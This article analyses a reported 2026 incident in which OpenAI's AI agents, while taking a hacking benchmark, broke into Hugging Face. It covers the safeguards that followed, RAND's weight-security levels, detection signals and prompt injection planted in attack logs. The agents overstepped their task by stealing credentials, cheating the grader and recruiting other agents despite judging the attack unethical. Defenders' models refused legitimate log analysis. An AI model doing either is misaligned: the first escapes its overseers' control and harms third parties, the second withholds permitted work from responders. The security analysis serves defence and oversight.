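On 28 September, during the pause that followed, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safeguards before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases of the kind used in aviation.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced the offline training on 23 October. Models in training now search a stored copy of the web. Constantin notes that isolation is still incomplete, because some tests need outside connections, both to run and to let people watch them. OpenAI's testing agents found no easy way out that its monitors would have missed, but the company expects future models to find flaws it doesn't know about. Anthropic had cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations two weeks earlier.

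The promised shutdown tool appears to be Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists under 9 November as a way to track and stop AI workloads. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, sets out the company's safeguards from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that research models stop producing output within 35 seconds of being ordered to stop.

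Those 35 seconds start when someone gives the order. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting worrying activity, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. In July, agents had Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board 29 minutes after uploading the malicious file. A response that took the full hour would have been too late to prevent that, but an early alert could have prevented it. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The automatic stop removes the delay when a model gets online.

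These measures use computing power and delay research, which would burden a smaller laboratory more. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. It paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, so those researchers should have lost less time than others. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company concluded isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

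### RAND's security levels

Laboratories often describe how well they protect model weights with a scale from the American research institute RAND. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues set it out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each of its five levels names the attackers that a laboratory should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
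| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states |

A data worker affects a laboratory's security level only if someone can use it to reach the model weights. Hugging Face's workers in July were open to anyone with an account and held credentials that led to administrator rights. A laboratory that kept its weights within reach of such a worker would have trouble claiming SL3, however well it guarded its buildings and screened its staff. If the worker runs on a separate cluster and its credentials open only one dataset at a time, it hardly affects the level.

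RAND recommends keeping model weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing how many people can use them. For the highest security level, it proposes completely isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave. A model the size of Beam, with 501.3 billion parameters at two bytes each, takes up about a terabyte. A thief would need more than 11 days to copy it over a connection limited to one megabyte a second, which gives defenders time to notice. The same limit would not protect credentials, because the 136 keys that the agents found in one place at Hugging Face would pass through it in well under a second.

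The networks that RAND proposes for SL5 are more isolated than OpenAI's offline training environment, which still has some outside connections. But training data has to enter even an isolated network, and RAND's scale does not measure whether an attacker could alter that data on the way in, because the scale is about theft. A worker that can overwrite other people's converted datasets could corrupt a laboratory's model even if nobody could steal its weights.

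## Whether AI attackers change the threat model

RAND's levels rank attackers by their resources, from amateurs to the most capable states. The July intruder is hard to place on that scale because it was a large group of AI agents that belonged to a well-known laboratory and that nobody had told to attack Hugging Face. Security specialists disagree about whether such attackers call for a new threat model or defenders only need to apply existing advice.

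OpenAI argues that the threat model has to change, and that organisations should stop assuming a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, follows a fixed order, or slows down when people run out of attention. Agents can build on one another's discoveries and combine small weaknesses that look harmless on their own. Hugging Face similarly wrote that AI makes a broad, prolonged campaign cheaper to run.

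Horatau sees the incident as a failure of ordinary security work. He argues that almost everything OpenAI presents as an ability of its models depended equally on the environment around them. OpenAI let its agents write to a shared package store, which meant they could also use it to exchange messages. OpenAI's cleanup left enough key material for a different model to make itself an administrator again on 19 July. Immersive Labs' *The robot did it* makes a similar case about Hugging Face. Isolated workers, strict egress rules and narrow credentials were standard advice long before AI agents became a concern.

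OpenAI agrees that agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that isolation and limited privileges matter as much as ever. The two positions differ on how much more dangerous an ordinary mistake becomes when agents are looking for it.

### Flaws and speed

The critics are right that the kinds of flaw were not new. Hugging Face concluded in its timeline, which skybrian quotes, that a capable human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses. The agents did discover unreported flaws in OpenAI's package store, which ran JFrog's Artifactory. Willison (2026) notes that one Artifactory release lists eight flaws credited to OpenAI staff. Finding them took skill, but at least one was of a familiar type. Artifactory rebuilt saved Ruby objects before checking that they were safe, which is much the same mistake as opening an untrusted pickle.

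The agents' use of several flaws together was more unusual. iximiuz Labs, which specialises in containers, expected attackers to chain flaws but was surprised that agents are already good at finding attack routes that combine several.

The AI agents' speed mattered less in the July attack on Hugging Face than most accounts suggest. They were inside for about two and a half days, and a good human team working through the weekend might have got just as far. Immersive Labs says speed only matters once an attacker is inside a network that lets them move around freely.

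Many networks let intruders move around freely, and there an AI agent can finish an attack before anyone responds. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack on 10 May 2026 in which an agent logged in to a gateway server and copied an entire internal database in less than two minutes. Even an engineer who saw the alert at once would probably have been too late. A company that relies on staff to stop attacks in progress also needs automatic limits, such as a cap on requests per worker or token.

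### What 5,000 attempts can achieve

Hugging Face emphasizes the number of attempts most. Suppose each attempt to break into a service succeeds once in 1,000 times, and no attempt affects any other. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. With 100 attempts, which a patient person might manage, that chance is 9.5%. With 5,000 attempts, it is 99.3%, even though the attacker is no more skilled.

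Real attempts are not independent, because they all meet the same defences. If a service has no flaw that the agents can find, attempt number 5,000 fails for the same reason as the first. Suppose that one service in ten has a flaw, which each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of finding, and the other nine have none. The average success rate is still one in 1,000, but extra attempts achieve much less:

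| Attempts on one service | Chance of a break-in if every attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance | Chance of a break-in if only one service in ten has a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 10.0% |

In the table's last column, the agents find nearly every flaw and then get no further. In *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team*, Evron says the lesson that stayed with him was that "agents find a way". The table suggests that they need a flaw to exploit, so removing a flaw helps more than slowing the attacker down.

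In OpenAI's experience with ExploitGym, models passed 700 of the 898 tasks across many attempts, though probably by cheating in some cases. They never passed the other 198, however many attempts they made. In July, SANS Internet Storm Center had reassured its readers that the strongest models solved only about 10–20% of such tasks, which was roughly right for the scores published in May.

Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. Once one agent had made a Hugging Face worker return its secrets, agents in separate test runs copied the technique, and their chance of success became far better than one in 1,000. But agents running the same model tend to overlook the same things, so 700 copies are probably less effective than 700 different hackers. It would be meaningless to put Hugging Face's 17,600 recorded actions into the formula, both because attempts depend on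 each other and because many of the actions were steps in the same attempt.

Making many attempts helps an attacker most when a service has many places to attack. Martin Alderson, whom Willison quotes, says Hugging Face has more interfaces that run untrusted models and code than he can count.

### Coordination and cost

The agents' coordination is the best evidence for OpenAI's side. Wijk and colleagues found that one agent, while it was active, gave out about a tenth of all assignments on the message board. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that could be traced back to it. Agents agreed on words for claiming a job or telling others to stop. Some recruited agents that had little time left, persuading them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. The investigators believe the group reached some results that even a long-running agent of similar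 ability would probably not have reached alone.

The group could also change direction quickly. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90% soon joined it. Few criminal gangs or state agencies could move 500 people to a new target within a day.

The agents wasted a lot of this effort. They duplicated work, got into conflicts, and in the period studied never found a general way to fool the ExploitGym grader. Horatau would add that they could cooperate only because OpenAI had given them shared credentials and a place to write. That explains how the July agents cooperated, but it shouldn't reassure anyone else much, because a criminal who runs a group of agents can give them a message board. One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which was written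 in a personal capacity.

Clark, who directs threat research at the security company Sysdig, thinks the main change is in cost. An attacker who uses scripts has to write a new one for each kind of target. An agent works out what to do as it goes, so the main expense of attacking another target is computing power. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) had warned that this could favour attackers, because a defender may be unable to afford the best AI for every system, while an attacker needs it for only one.

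An attack made up of cheap attempts can still be expensive. Just studying the July agents' transcripts took $400,000 worth of model access, so running the agents was probably not cheap either. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, also quoted by Willison, believes that an open-weight model from 2025 with suitable tools could break out of a similar sandbox and hack most networks. If he is right, ordinary criminals could already carry out this kind of attack, but he was giving an opinion and did not report a test.

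### Habits that gave the agents away

Agents repeat themselves more than a careful human would. In the May attack, the agent made 12 redundant requests for stored secrets in 22 seconds. In July, agents went back to earlier leads and repeated thefts that had already worked. Their working environments were short-lived and started from scratch, so an agent often had to rebuild its tools and might not know what another agent had already taken.

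This repetition helps defenders only if they count requests by the right identifier. The May agent sent its 12 requests from 11 network addresses, so a limit on requests per address would have missed it. A limit per credential would have had a better chance of catching it.

Clark lists other signs that an AI model was at work. The commands marked where each result ended and cut long results short, which makes sense if a model with limited memory has to read them. A planning note in Chinese, meaning "See what else we can do", had ended up among the commands. Clark accepts that a well-made human script could show any one of the formatting habits. His argument that the agent must have guessed the names of the database tables it copied is less convincing, because the agent had asked for a list of the tables eight seconds before copying the first one.

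Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training institute SANS, recommends exploiting agents' difficulty in telling real credentials from decoys. A company can plant fake keys and accounts that no employee would use. An agent that tries every credential it finds will probably try these too, which triggers an alert much more reliable than one set off by an odd-looking request.

In July, Hugging Face had many weak signals but no urgent alert. Lee says the agents' early probes each looked too minor to escalate. noze reports that several security tools detected something but nobody connected their signals. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* instead says the company's AI system connected them but failed to alert on-call staff. Either version is an ordinary failure of the kind Horatau describes.

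Understanding what the agents had done was harder. They sent their traffic through reputable public websites and encoded much of it, so a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze. The logs also contained agents' monologues, and Lee warns that investigators will increasingly face evidence that an agent has partly invented.

Clark expects lists of known attack sequences to become less useful, because an agent can act differently on each target. He recommends looking for what an intruder is trying to do, such as reading credentials or copying a database. Elastic, which sells detection software, says its existing rules look for the behaviours seen in July. Agents therefore seem fairly easy to notice, as long as someone has set up an alert for the right behaviour and a person or an automatic control acts on it.

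### Other attacks by AI agents

Hugging Face was not the first victim of an attack involving AI agents, but people had different roles in the earlier cases.

OSS Malta's *AI-Fueled Cyberattack* is about an espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's model Claude. Lee says that in incidents before July 2026, a human was always directing the AI or at least supervising it. Those are very different levels of involvement, but in either case people wanted the attack to happen.

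sysdesign-wiki's *When an AI agent came knocking* (2026) summarises a report from the software company Datadog about an agent called hackerbot-claw, which probed nine code repositories at six organisations in about five days. The summary says human attackers cannot match this, but nine repositories in five days is fewer than two a day, which a person could manage. It is more impressive if the agent needed no supervision.

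On 10 May, an attacker used a known flaw to break into an internet-exposed copy of marimo, a tool for writing and running Python that is popular for data work. Clark attributes what followed to an agent. He says the attack took under an hour, but his timestamps cover 69 minutes, including a 48-minute break before the attacker first used the stolen cloud credentials. Clark thinks the attacker was moving the credentials from one set of tools to another during the break, and a person may well have been involved then.

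Sysdig saw another attack through the same marimo flaw on 29 May. According to Plushcap's *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane*, the agent broke out of a container and obtained cluster credentials, much as OpenAI's agents did six weeks later.

The case most relevant to model weights is Jadepuffer, ransomware that Sysdig described in July. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that a later version targeted trained AI models on company networks, because they are expensive to replace and may have no backup. Since the attacker only has to make the weights unusable, an offline copy would help, but limits on how fast data can leave a network would not.

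| Attack | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, reported November 2025 | Worked for state-sponsored hackers | Directed or at least supervised it |
| hackerbot-claw, reported March 2026 | Probed code repositories | Presumably launched it, with any later role unclear |
| marimo, 10 May 2026 | Ran the later stages | Probably chose the target, and may have stepped in partway |
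| marimo, 29 May 2026 | Ran the whole attack, according to Sysdig | Presumably launched it |
| Jadepuffer, July 2026 | Ran the whole attack, according to Sysdig | Presumably built and launched it |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Chose the target and ran the whole attack | Set a hacking test with a different target |

Lee calls the Hugging Face intrusion the first publicly documented fully autonomous attack, but Sysdig had already described Jadepuffer in almost the same words. Both descriptions can be fair, because "autonomous" may mean that an agent needs no help after someone launches it against a victim, or that nobody chose a victim at all. Only the July agents clearly meet the second definition. Three of the other cases come from Sysdig, which sells intrusion detection tools and inferred the agents' role from the traces they left.

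### When the defenders' models refused

Hugging Face used AI to detect and reconstruct the intrusion, but the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack logs. noze, citing Hugging Face's timeline, names these models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and says the safeguards treated analyzing an attack the same as carrying one out. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It ran the model on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the logs did not go to an outside provider.

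The refusals are understandable, because a provider that sees only attack code cannot reliably tell an investigator from a criminal. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards and was passing its experience on to the providers. But the safeguards delayed the victim, while the agents carried on unhindered because OpenAI had switched theirs off. Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, said in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading provider offered a verified way for legitimate responders to get past such blocks.

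OpenAI's safeguards at first interfered with the work of Wijk and colleagues too, until the company made an exception and gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the cybersecurity filters, which they call crucial. However, they were working at OpenAI's offices at its invitation, and a company that discovers an intruder outside working hours cannot count on getting the same access.

Lee therefore advises companies to test an open-weight model before they need one, and SANS Internet Storm Center suggests trying it on real malicious files. A company that waits for an emergency may find that its model refuses the work or does it badly.

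Attack logs are also untrusted data. An intruder can leave text in them meant to give the defenders' model new instructions. Datadog apparently faced something similar with hackerbot-claw. The model that handled reports about Datadog's code replied that it would follow its "actual instructions" and continued with the analysis. Another model might follow the intruder's instructions, so the model that reads the logs should run in a sandbox without useful credentials, like any other data worker.

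### An attacker with no criminal motive

A company usually starts its threat model by listing who might want to harm it. Hugging Face would have had little reason to include OpenAI, a customer. The agents attacked because they thought Hugging Face had something that would help them pass a test. A small research group that keeps a benchmark's private answers could likewise become a target for any model taking that benchmark, even if it has no enemies and nothing a thief could sell.

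For the laboratory that runs the model, the attacker is more like an insider. It starts on the laboratory's own network with working credentials, but background checks and the threat of prison have no effect on it. The laboratory can't rely on its good judgement either. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, then joined in to help the others. OpenAI's training had made this more likely. The company's later review found that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems had increased during training runs that produced the main model involved, and that training had sometimes rewarded both.

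Unlike a human insider, the model can be changed and tested again. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the systems around it while taking ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model had the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its ordinary users. That is encouraging for preventing accidents, but criminals running their own agents would leave those instructions out.

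The agents' lack of malice probably limited the damage in July, but a different task might have given them a reason to alter popular models.

The legal position is also unclear when the attacker is an AI. On his blog, Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the main American law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm, a student's 1988 experiment that spread across the early internet and led to his conviction. A reader replied that prosecutors could prove intent in the Morris case, whereas OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness, which the law was not written for. Schneier also suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

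A victim has to respond before those questions are settled. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it, so it had to respond as it would to a hostile intruder. A laboratory that recognises its own model in an attack can at least tell the victim what happened and which credentials to revoke. OpenAI did this on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.
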